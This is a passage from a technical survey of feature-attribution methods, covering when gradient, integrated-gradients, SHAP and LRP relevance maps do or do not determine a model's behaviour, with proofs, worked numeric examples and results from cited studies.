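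IG-Lens leaves out the effect a layer has through the attention and feed-forward blocks above it. If a layer writes something that becomes readable only after a later head copies it, IG-Lens attributes the contribution to the later layer. Nguyen accepts this limitation in exchange for an exact sum, and proposes ablation tests to check whether the layers IG-Lens picks out are the ones that matter. The scores also depend on which layers one chooses, because each chosen layer's score includes the contribution of any skipped layers just below it.

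The proof shows only that the map's total determines how much the predicted token's probability rises above f(baseline). Nguyen's baseline is an average of hidden states over the prompt, so f(baseline) varies between prompts, and the total alone does not determine the probability itself. This hardly mattered in the Vietnam example, where the baseline probability was close to zero. The map also does not determine the probabilities of the other tokens. Two prompts could have the same score at every layer and the same 0.9 probability for the predicted token, but divide the remaining 0.1 among different tokens.

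### Recovering all the probabilities from one gradient

Shu's theorem, on image classifiers, recovers every class probability from a single map whose scores need not sum to anything. Let z be the logits of a classifier with C classes and p the probabilities that a softmax computes from them. J is the matrix of derivatives of each probability with respect to each input number. The map is

R = Jᵀp

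This is a vector-Jacobian product, which can be computed in one backward pass without constructing J. It is also the gradient of ½(p₁² + … + p_C²). That quantity is largest when the model puts all its probability on one class, so R shows how each pixel affects the concentration of the prediction.

Suppose the network is piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are, and consider only inputs in one region where no unit switches on or off. There the logits are z = Ax + b, with A and b constant. The derivative of the softmax then gives J = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)A, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and the map splits into two factors:

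R = Aᵀg(p), where gₖ(p) = pₖ² − (p₁² + … + p_C²) · pₖ

Inside the region, the map R depends on the input only through the probabilities p. Inputs with equal probabilities therefore have equal maps, so R is invariant for p. Sufficiency requires recovering g(p) from R and then p from g(p), and each step needs a condition.

1. No nonzero vector v whose entries sum to zero satisfies Aᵀv = 0. The entries of g(p) always sum to zero, so under this condition R determines g(p). The condition fails if, for example, the logits of two classes respond identically to every pixel.
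2. No nonzero vector v of the same kind satisfies (2diag(p) − 2ppᵀ − ‖p‖²I)v = 0, where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities and I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is the derivative of g, so any small change in p then changes g(p).

Shu proves that if both conditions hold at an input x₀, there is a smooth decoder h such that h(R(x)) = p(x) for every x in some neighbourhood of x₀. The conditions make the derivative of R with respect to p injective, so the constant-rank theorem gives a local inverse. The result also holds for a map restricted to a fixed set of pixels if the first condition holds for the corresponding columns of A. The decoder uses A, so it requires the model as well as the map.

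### The two-class case

With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class, and let a₁ and a₂ be the gradients of the two logits. The formula reduces to

R = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) · (a₁ − a₂)

The direction of the map is fixed, and only its size and sign depend on the prediction. At p = 0.5 the map is zero everywhere. As p rises from 0.5, the map grows until p is about 0.789, then shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

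So two different probabilities can give the same map. At p = 0.60 the factor is 0.60 · 0.40 · 0.20 = 0.048, and it is 0.048 again at p ≈ 0.942. A bank that approves loans above a probability of 0.9 would reject the first applicant and approve the second, though their maps would be identical. This can happen even within a single region. For instance, a linear classifier's whole input space is one region, and inputs with log-odds of 0.405 and 2.80 give these two probabilities.

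Shu's theorem is consistent with this because it is local. The map rises with p near p = 0.60 and falls near p = 0.942, so it determines p within each neighbourhood. Local inversion fails where the derivative 6p(1 − p) − 1 is zero, which is at the maximum, p = ½ + 1/(2√3) ≈ 0.789, and at its mirror image, 0.211. Every neighbourhood of such a point contains pairs of different probabilities with equal maps. Between 0.211 and 0.789 the map always rises with p, so anyone who knows that the prediction lies in that range can recover it.

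Predictions close to the maximum are nearly as bad in practice. The factor is 0.0938 at p = 0.75 and 0.0945 at p = 0.82. These values differ by less than one percent, so modest rounding would make them indistinguishable. Shu notes more generally that predictions violating the second condition are rare, but predictions close to them make the inverse numerically unstable.

### From the model's probabilities to the true label

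Recovering p shows what the model predicts, which may be wrong. Shu proves that if p equals the true class probabilities throughout the neighbourhood, then R is minimal sufficient, in the statistical sense, for the label there.

When p is wrong, Shu bounds the loss. Let I(X; Y) be the mutual information between image and label, a measure of how much one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let η be the true class probabilities and q(p) the best prediction of the label that anyone could make from p alone. Within the neighbourhood,

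I(X; Y) − I(R; Y) = E[KL(η ‖ q(p))] ≤ E[KL(η ‖ p)]

where E is an average over images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The left side is the label information that the map lacks. The right side is how wrong the model's probabilities are.

The bound can be loose. If a model outputs 0.6 whenever the true probability is 0.8, and distorts every other probability just as consistently, the divergence at that point is about 0.092 nats. But someone who knows the distortion can undo it, so the map loses no information about the label. Correct probabilities therefore guarantee sufficiency but are not required for it. It is enough for the model to give different probabilities to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

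### What Shu checked, and why transformers fall outside the proof

Shu tested the first condition on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with 500 images from each of three datasets. Shu restricted A to the pixels in an automatically chosen foreground and checked whether its rank equalled the number of classes, a slightly stronger condition than the theorem requires.

| Dataset | Classes | Images with full row rank |
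|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 401 of 500 (80.2%) |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 500 of 500 (100%) |

This is reasonable support for the first condition, though numerical rank depends on the threshold below which a number counts as zero. The first condition is also easier to satisfy, since even the bird images, which had 200 classes, averaged about 8,000 foreground pixels. Shu did not test the second condition, which fails at p ≈ 0.789, or measure how far the model's probabilities were from the true ones.

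The proof does not cover a standard transformer. Softmax attention, layer normalisation and smooth activations such as GELU are curved functions, so there is no region in which A stays constant. Freezing them does not help, because each input then has its own matrix A and the neighbourhood in the theorem shrinks to a point. Shu gives only a first-order approximation for smooth networks. In a transformer, both factors of R = A(x)ᵀg(p) depend on the input, so two prompts with the same probabilities can have different maps. A change in A can also offset a change in p, leaving the map the same even though the probabilities differ.

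### Recovering the response to edits

A larger map can recover more than the current probabilities. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) studies a matrix with one row per class, one column per input value and a final column for the biases. The entry for class k and input i is the gradient × input score xᵢ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, and each row sums to the logit of its class.

For a ReLU network, this matrix determines the function near the input, provided that no input number is zero and the input is not on the boundary between regions. Inside a region the logits are Ax + b. Dividing column i of the matrix by xᵢ gives column i of A, and the last column is b. The matrix and the input are therefore enough to compute every logit for any edit that stays inside the region. If xᵢ is zero, its column is zero whatever the slope, so the matrix doesn't show how the logits respond to that input. Armenta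 also proves the converse, that networks which agree near the input have the same matrix, so the matrix and the local function determine each other.

The restriction to piecewise-affine networks is again essential. The functions x₁ · x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 have the same output, gradient and matrix at (1, 1), yet they respond differently when both inputs change. Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the input. For a smooth network such as a transformer, the matrix determines the outputs and their first derivatives, which is only enough to approximate the effects of small edits.

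The matrix is also much larger than a heat map. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of ten tokens with 768 numbers each, it would have about 384 million entries. A more complete map is also not always more useful. When Armenta tried to detect adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) on a small image network, five of six detectors worked better with ordinary hidden activations than with the matrix.

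### Gradients at every input

If the gradient is available at every input, it determines the function up to a constant, and the model need not be piecewise affine. For any differentiable f,

f(x) = f(0) + ∫₀¹ ∇f(αx) · x dα

A model's outputs at two inputs differ by the integral of its gradient along a path between them. Two models with the same gradient everywhere can therefore differ only by a constant, and one known output determines that constant. Integrated gradients from a fixed baseline, if known for every input, also determine the model up to a constant, because by completeness they sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

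This applies to a transformer as a function of its embeddings, but with a separate unknown constant for each prompt length, because no path connects prompts of different lengths. "Every input" must also include the points between token embeddings, which no real prompt reaches. For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single integer and the model computes f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π). The derivative, 1 − cos(2πx), is zero at every integer n, even though f(n) = n. Someone who saw gradients only at real tokens would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its input.

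A learner who knows the architecture may need few gradients to reconstruct the model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) observe that a single gradient reveals a linear model. They also give an algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The gradient is constant between the boundaries where units switch on or off, so the algorithm searches along a random line for places where the gradient jumps. Each jump equals one unit's weights, up to sign. The jump alone doesn't determine on which side of its boundary the unit is active. For example, the gradients of max(3x, 0) and max(−3x, 0) both jump by 3 at zero. The algorithm uses a few function values to find the active side.

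The algorithm needs on the order of h log h queries if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Learning from outputs alone takes at least on the order of d · h queries, where d is the number of inputs. Their more general heuristic trains a copy to match the observed gradients. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that it took 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 label queries. The gradient attacks that the survey describes in detail target linear models, small ReLU networks and convolutional image classifiers.

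*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that outputs alone can be enough to recover the parameters of an attention model. The model is a single head that scores each token by xᵢᵀWx_N, where x_N is the last token, and outputs the softmax-weighted average of the numbers xᵢ · v. With a one-token input the weight is 1 and the output is x · v, so d such queries reveal the vector v. With two tokens the softmax becomes a sigmoid, which the learner can invert to get one linear equation in W. The procedure takes on the order of d² queries.

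Gradients would reduce this number. If a is the weight on the first of two tokens, the derivative of the output with respect to that token is

a · v + a(1 − a) · ((x₁ − x₂) · v) · Wx₂

The learner already knows v and can work out a from the output, so one gradient gives the whole vector Wx₂ rather than a single equation about it. About d + 1 queries are then enough. In the two-token head from earlier, v = 4, a = ¾ and the derivative is 3.824, so W = (3.824 − 3) / (3/16 · 4) ≈ 1.099, which is ln 3. The frozen gradient is only the a · v term, which equals 3 and does not contain W.

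In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that queries cannot in general identify the parameters of a model with several heads, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, if two heads have the same W, only the sum of their vectors v affects the output. Gradient queries cannot remove this ambiguity either, since models that agree on every input also have the same gradient at every input.

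## Proofs that a relevance map can leave behaviour undetermined

Integrated gradients determine a model up to a constant if they are available at every input. But an applicant who receives an explanation of one loan decision has the scores for only one input, and may know nothing else about the model. Several theorems show that very different models can produce the same scores for that input, and that these models can differ on the question the applicant wants to answer.

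### Equal scores and opposite slopes

When a model has a single input feature, completeness makes that feature's integrated gradients (IG) score equal to the whole change in output between the baseline and the input. With baseline 0 and input x = 1, the functions x and 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1, so both give a score of 1. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, respectively. If x is an applicant's income in suitable units, raising it from 1 to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.88.

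The same trick works for any differentiable model with several inputs. Suppose feature j is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and add to the model the term

c · xⱼ · (1 − xⱼ)

This term is zero at both ends of the path and involves no other feature, so adding it leaves the output at the input and every IG score unchanged. But it changes the slope for feature j by −c, and c can be any number. (With c = 2, it turns x into 3x − 2x².) If all such models are possible, the slope can take any value for the same output and full IG map.

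### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP scores a feature by the average change in output when its actual value becomes known. The average is taken over different sets of already-known features, with unknown features drawn from a baseline distribution. For SHAP, completeness means that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution.

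The theorem concerns the model's response when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value xⱼ. Pick any two responses, g₀ and g₁, such as a rising line and a falling line. The null hypothesis is that the model follows g₀ in this range, and the alternative is that it follows g₁. There are two assumptions:

1. Feature j can take any value in an interval around xⱼ that is wider than the range, and the baseline has some probability in the part of the interval outside the range. If the baseline is a single point, its value for feature j must be more than δ away from xⱼ.
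2. The class of possible models includes functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when g₀ and g₁ are themselves piecewise linear.

Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its map,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

These are again worst cases over the models on each side of the test, and tossing a coin does equally well.

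The proof leaves the model's response near the input unchanged and alters it elsewhere to produce the required score. For a model that depends only on feature j, with a single baseline point b below the range, linearity and completeness give feature j a score of g(xⱼ) − f(b) and every other feature a score of 0. The score for feature j equals φ if the response continues from the edge of the range in a straight line that reaches g(xⱼ) − φ at b.

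For example, let δ = 0.1 and let the output near x = 1 be 2 − x, which falls as x rises. At x = 0.9 the output is 1.1. A line from there to 0 at the baseline gives a score of 1, a line to −4 gives 5, and a line to 1 gives 0. If the baseline is a distribution, one adjusts the slope of the line until the average output has the required value. Doing this for both g₀ and g₁ with the same φ produces two models with the same map but opposite test results.

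The map is therefore neither sufficient nor invariant for the local response. A positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score does not show that the feature has no effect nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of inferring no effect from a score near zero. In an analysis of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

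The theorem does not strictly apply to most transformers, because they are smooth functions and its second assumption requires a model to be exactly piecewise linear outside the range. However, the term c · xⱼ · (1 − xⱼ) is also smooth, so smoothness alone does not rule out models with equal maps and opposite slopes. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

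### Average cases and trained networks

Beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often a score has the wrong sign in the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the input x = 1, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. Any complete and linear method gives the score 0.4a − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. In general, they find an error rate between 25% and 50% when the baseline has mean 0 and the average of xⁿ over it is between ½ and 1.

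Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, not just models with random coefficients, on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three contained images (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset with different random seeds, using small ReLU networks for the tables and convolutional networks for the images. Average test accuracy ranged from 80% on credit approval and CIFAR-10 to 100% on wine. The abalone networks, which predicted a number, had a mean squared error of 4.5.

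For each network they took 20 test inputs and made 20 copies of each, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then asked two questions about the feature:

- Does raising it give a higher average output than lowering it? An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know this.
- Does varying it change the output unusually strongly, with a variance above the 80th percentile for the dataset? Someone checking whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature needs to know this.

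To get an answer from a relevance map, Bilodeau and colleagues compared its score with each of 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum, though both were often near chance. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients at slightly perturbed inputs) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network near the input). Every method was close to random guessing on images. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide.

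These results show that the failure also occurs in models that were not specially constructed, but they are weaker evidence about language models. None of the networks was a transformer, and Bilodeau and colleagues present the results as curves without summary numbers. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled only ten pixels per test. The plain gradient's failure in these experiments is also puzzling, because the gradient must be correct for small enough changes. They report similar results for changes from 1% to 50% of a feature's range, and say that with smaller changes, limited numerical precision sometimes left the output exactly the same. Precision may therefore explain part of the image result.

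Retraining raises a separate problem for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful and meet two other common demands at once.

### When a gradient is enough

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient also has no baseline, so altering the model far from the input does not change the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the gradient is reliable for questions about infinitesimal changes, including some on which complete and linear methods do no better than guessing.

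But how small a change has to be depends on the model. The functions 0 and 10,000x² both have a gradient of 0 at x = 0, but moving x by 0.01 leaves the first at 0 and raises the second to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues state their formal proposition with one size of change for a whole class of models, but in the proof they choose the size separately for each model. The proposition holds only if the models in the class share a limit on how fast their gradients can change.

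Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For one feature, Taylor's theorem then gives

|f(x + t) − f(x) − t · f′(x)| ≤ ½βt²

The sign of the slope therefore gives the correct direction of change for every step shorter than 2|f′(x)|/β. For 3x − 2x² at x = 1, the slope is −1 and β is 4, so the guarantee covers steps shorter than ½. It cannot extend to longer steps, because lowering x by exactly ½ leaves the output unchanged at 1.

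The same limit can make IG useful. Dividing a feature's IG score by the distance the feature travels gives the output's average slope in that feature along the path, which differs from the slope at the input by at most ½β times the length of the path. For 3x − 2x², the score is 1 and the possible error is 2, so the score does not determine whether the output rises or falls with x near the input. If β were 1, the possible error would be ½, and a score of 1 would guarantee that the output rises. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting the slope alone does not help, because their proof still works with piecewise linear models whose slopes are bounded.

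Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study the role of the model class more generally. They start with every model in the class that gives the observed output at the input, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at randomly drawn points. An explanation that merely repeats the output is uninformative because it rules out no further models.

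| Explanation | Models considered possible | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear functions with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Gradient | Differentiable functions within a small distance of a linear one | No |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs from −1 to 1 | No |
| Gradient | Functions with bounded gradients | No |
| Gradient | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a bounded rate | Yes |
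| Gradient, with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby | Functions with bounded gradients | Yes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | No |
| SHAP | Decision trees of limited depth | Yes, with enough points |

The negative results for gradients have a common proof. It takes the function in the class that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until its gradient there matches the observed gradient. A small enough neighbourhood contains none of the labelled points, so the fit is as good as before. A bound on how fast the gradient changes prevents such sharp bends. SHAP is less local, but deep trees can fit the labels using tiny regions that have almost no effect on the averages SHAP uses.

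This definition is a coarse measure of usefulness. It counts an explanation as informative if complexity falls at all, so an informative explanation may reveal very little. Conversely, a gradient that is uninformative about the class of all differentiable functions still gives the model's exact response to an infinitesimal change in the input. The table is best read as showing when a gradient at one input restricts the model's behaviour at other inputs.

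Günther and colleagues cite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem to support their conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. They suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple a model is, or provide explanations that hold throughout a stated region. They doubt that current methods without such additions would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

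These limits matter much less to someone who can run the model. An auditor who wants to know what a higher income would do can change the income and run the application again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate its cost. Suppose the model's slope is at most L, and an effect of size ε occurs somewhere within a range δ of one feature. They give the probability that n random trials detect the effect as

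1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect it with over 90% probability. When ten features can vary together, an estimated 20,000 trials are necessary. These figures assume that the largest effect is not at the edge of the range, where random trials are less likely to find it.

### Edits outside the observed activations

Researchers who study a model's internal activations can face a similar gap. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns thousands of directions, called features, and rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few of them. To find the features behind a behaviour, they usually run many prompts and look for features whose activity correlates with it. They then edit those features, for example by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*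 (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such correlations can predict the effect of the edit.

Let H be the activations for a prompt, F(H) the output that the rest of the model computes from them, and Δ(H) the edit. The first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts, is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Let V be the set of all directions obtainable by combining differences between observed activations. Choose one observed activation x₁ and a vector ζ that is perpendicular to V, and define

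F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

At every observed activation x, the difference x − x₁ is in V, so the added term is zero and the output stays the same. Every correlation, rank test or regression coefficient computed from the observed activations and outputs therefore stays the same. But the gradient of F_ζ is ∇F + ζ, so the first-order effect becomes α + ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū is not in V, it has a part perpendicular to V, and choosing ζ as a multiple of that part can give the effect any value.

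For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (h₁, h₂) = (1, 2) and (3, 2), with outputs 4 and 8. The function 2h₁ + 2 + t · (h₂ − 2) fits both prompts for every t. Adding 1 to h₂ changes the output by t, but the two prompts don't determine t. Guo and colleagues describe the construction as an extension of a 2020 argument by Anders and colleagues about the gradients of classifiers.

Limiting how fast the gradient changes does not help, because the added term is linear and leaves that rate unchanged. More varied prompts do help, because if the observed activations differ in every direction, V is the whole space and there is no nonzero ζ to add. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length, so V had at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of an edit typically lay outside it. The gap might be smaller with many more prompts.

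The proof also assumes that adding a linear term to one possible F gives another possible F. This may well be false for the upper layers of a trained transformer, but a researcher who relies on that would have to show which linear terms the architecture or training excludes.

Access to the model's gradients removes this gap. The added term changes the gradient by ζ at every activation, including the observed ones, so a single gradient distinguishes F from F_ζ. In an open model, one backward pass per prompt computes ∇F, and multiplying it by the edit gives that prompt's contribution to α. This predicts the first-order effect, which Guo and colleagues also compare with the effects of actual edits. The effect of a large edit can differ from this prediction because the gradient may change over the course of the edit.

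### Stating what the map should determine

Guo and colleagues begin by stating their estimand, the quantity they want to know. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that all interpretability researchers should do this. They also ask researchers to state which interventions they are considering and to describe the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence. Evidence identifies an estimand only if the estimand has the same value throughout this class. In the one-feature example, an IG score of 1 therefore identifies f(1) − f(0) but not the slope at 1, which varies within the class.

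Stating the estimand can also settle whether a score is wrong. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone, independent of the signal. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. Its gradient is (1, −1), so x₂ scores −1 even though it has no statistical relationship with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, LRP, IG, SHAP and other methods for giving importance to such "suppressor" variables. The criticism is fair if the estimand is each variable's association with the target, but −1 is the correct score for x₂ if the estimand is the model's response to each variable.

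Joshi and colleagues classify estimands by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the two are associated, but an earlier layer might separately cause both. If editing the activations leads to more refusals, this shows the effect of that intervention on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns what edit would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

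They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same prompt with the edit applied. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had classified the request as harmful, because the researcher must first establish which edit corresponds to that classification.

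Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten papers on the internal mechanisms of models and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify its causal claims. Many instead supported those claims with good results on a validation measure, such as the effect of an ablation. A second audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30, found the same tendency, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. The lack of a dedicated section is weak evidence, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

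For a loan application, such a claim could be short. The estimand might be the change in the approval score when income alone rises by 0.1, and the assumption might be that, near the current income, the slope for income changes by at most 10 per unit of income. If the slope at the current income is 2, the score would rise by between 0.15 and 0.25. Without such a limit on how fast the slope can change, the gradient does not even determine whether the score would rise.

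## Models that behave alike but receive different maps

Two models can produce the same output for every input and still receive different relevance maps, just as models with equal maps can respond differently to the same edit. For example, an auditor comparing two versions of a loan model might see income's relevance score double and conclude that the model now relies more on income, when only the way the code computes the same result has changed.

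### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation invariant if any two models that give the same output on every input also receive the same map on every input. For a given input, the map then depends only on the function that the model computes. This is a weak requirement because it applies only to models that agree everywhere, including at points between token embeddings.

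Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the function a network computes, so the chain rule gives the same result however the network divides that function into layers. Gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG) and leave-one-out also satisfy it, since they use only the function's gradients or outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP and SmoothGrad to the methods that satisfy it. The paper lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline, as methods that do not.

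The guarantee assumes that the input and the scalar output stay fixed, but a language model has no obvious choice for either. GPT-2 and BERT, for example, add a position embedding to each token embedding. If the token embedding is 2, the position embedding is 1, and the model outputs three times their sum, the output is 9 and gradient × input gives the token embedding a score of 6. Adding 5 to every token embedding and subtracting 5 from every position embedding leaves the sums unchanged, so the model behaves the same on every prompt, but the token embedding's score rises to 21. Scoring the sum of the two embeddings, as Ali and colleagues do, gives 9 in both cases.

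### Logits that shift together

The choice of which output to explain causes a similar problem. Suppose two classifiers each have one input x and two classes, with logits (2x, 0) in the first and (0, −2x) in the second. A softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2x in both, so the classifiers give identical probabilities for every x. But the gradient of the first logit is 2 in the first classifier and 0 in the second. At x = 3, gradient × input for that logit therefore gives x a score of 6 in the first classifier and 0 in the second, although both assign the first class a probability of 0.998.

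Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) give the general form in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any differentiable function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but adds g's gradient to each logit's gradient. The probabilities alone therefore do not constrain any single logit's gradient.

Adding one vector u to every token's unembedding vector in a transformer leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every logit by the same amount, u · h, where h is the final normalised state. TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, makes a change of this kind by default when it loads a model, subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's. The loaded model gives the same probabilities as the original, but its individual logits have different gradients. A map that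 sums exactly to a logit also differs between the two models, because the shift changes the total it divides up.

Taking the difference between two logits removes the shift. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so models with the same probabilities have the same logit differences. The gradient of this difference is 2 in both classifiers. The logarithm of one probability also works in principle, but its gradient is 2(1 − p), which is about 0.005 at x = 3, so scores for a confident prediction would be close to zero.

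Explaining a difference in logits requires choosing an alternative token, which can be hard. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explained failures of small Qwen3 models by attributing the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a better one. They used only pairs in which substituting the better token put the model back on a correct path and the difference in logits exceeded 1. The share of failures with a suitable pair ranged from 17% on long tasks for AI agents to 41% on mathematics. They found the maps informative for some failures but not all.

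### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Researchers use the word relevance for the score that LRP passes backwards through the network. For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

where Rⱼ is the relevance of output j and Rᵢ that of input i. Each input receives a share in proportion to what it added to zⱼ, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. The bias bⱼ keeps its own share. An activation function has one input and one output, so it passes on all its relevance unchanged, which is known as the identity rule.

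Sundararajan and colleagues proved that LRP violates implementation invariance by rearranging the ReLU operations in a network. A pair of networks of this kind is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks agree on every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). If the rule leaves out the biases and divides all the relevance among the inputs, the first network's scores are (1.5, −0.5) and the second's are (2, −1). If the rule instead assigns each bias its share, both networks' scores are (3, −1), and the bias receives the remaining −1. So in this case the violation comes entirely from how the rule treats biases.

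Transformers need further rules for attention and normalisation. Ali and colleagues' conservative variant treats the attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, so the basic rule applies to both operations. All the relevance that reaches an attention head then goes to the value vectors (the transformed vectors that the head averages), and none goes to the queries and keys, which determine the weights.

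Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that an explanation should also cover how tokens influence the attention weights. Their method treats a head's output as a sum of terms, each an attention weight times a value, and works backwards in three steps:

1. It divides the output's relevance among the terms with the basic rule, then gives half of each term's share to the attention weight and half to the value.
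2. It passes the relevance of the weights through the softmax. If sᵢ is the score entering the softmax and aᵢ the resulting weight, the score receives R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ)).
3. It divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

The softmax step does not preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N tokens outputs 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero. They compare this default output to the bias of a linear layer, which can also absorb relevance. For normalisation, they keep the rule that preserves total relevance and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

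The two-token attention head from earlier shows how much the rules differ. Its tokens are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, its weights are ¾ and ¼, and its output is 8, the sum of 6, 1 and a bias of 1. AttnLRP assigns relevance of 3 and 0.5 to the values, and the same amounts to the attention weights. The scores entering the softmax are 2.197 and 1.099, so the second step turns the weights' relevance into 0.824 and −0.412. After the third step, the first token has relevance 3.412 and the second has 0.5.

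| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Absorbed by the softmax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 7.648 | 1 | 1 | – | 9.648 |
| Conservative LRP | 6 | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |
| AttnLRP | 3.412 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.088 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, removal by zero | 4 | 3 | – | – | 7 |

AttnLRP leaves 39% of the output in the softmax, so no token receives it. All three backward methods give x₂ a much lower score than leave-one-out does. Leave-one-out sets x₂ to zero, which removes its value and also makes the query zero, so each attention weight becomes ½. None of the three backward methods captures a change that large.

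### Rules as altered derivatives

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that both variants are gradient × input with some derivatives replaced. For a linear layer, suppose that the relevance of each output is zⱼδⱼ, where δⱼ is the derivative of the final score with respect to zⱼ. With ε = 0, the basic rule gives

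Rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼδⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ

The last sum is the derivative with respect to xᵢ, by the chain rule, so Rᵢ is again gradient × input. For a product ab with derivative δ, giving half the relevance to a means Rₐ = ½abδ. This is a times ½bδ, or half the true derivative. The other rules work the same way:

| Operation | Derivative in conservative LRP | Derivative in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
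| Linear layer | True | True |
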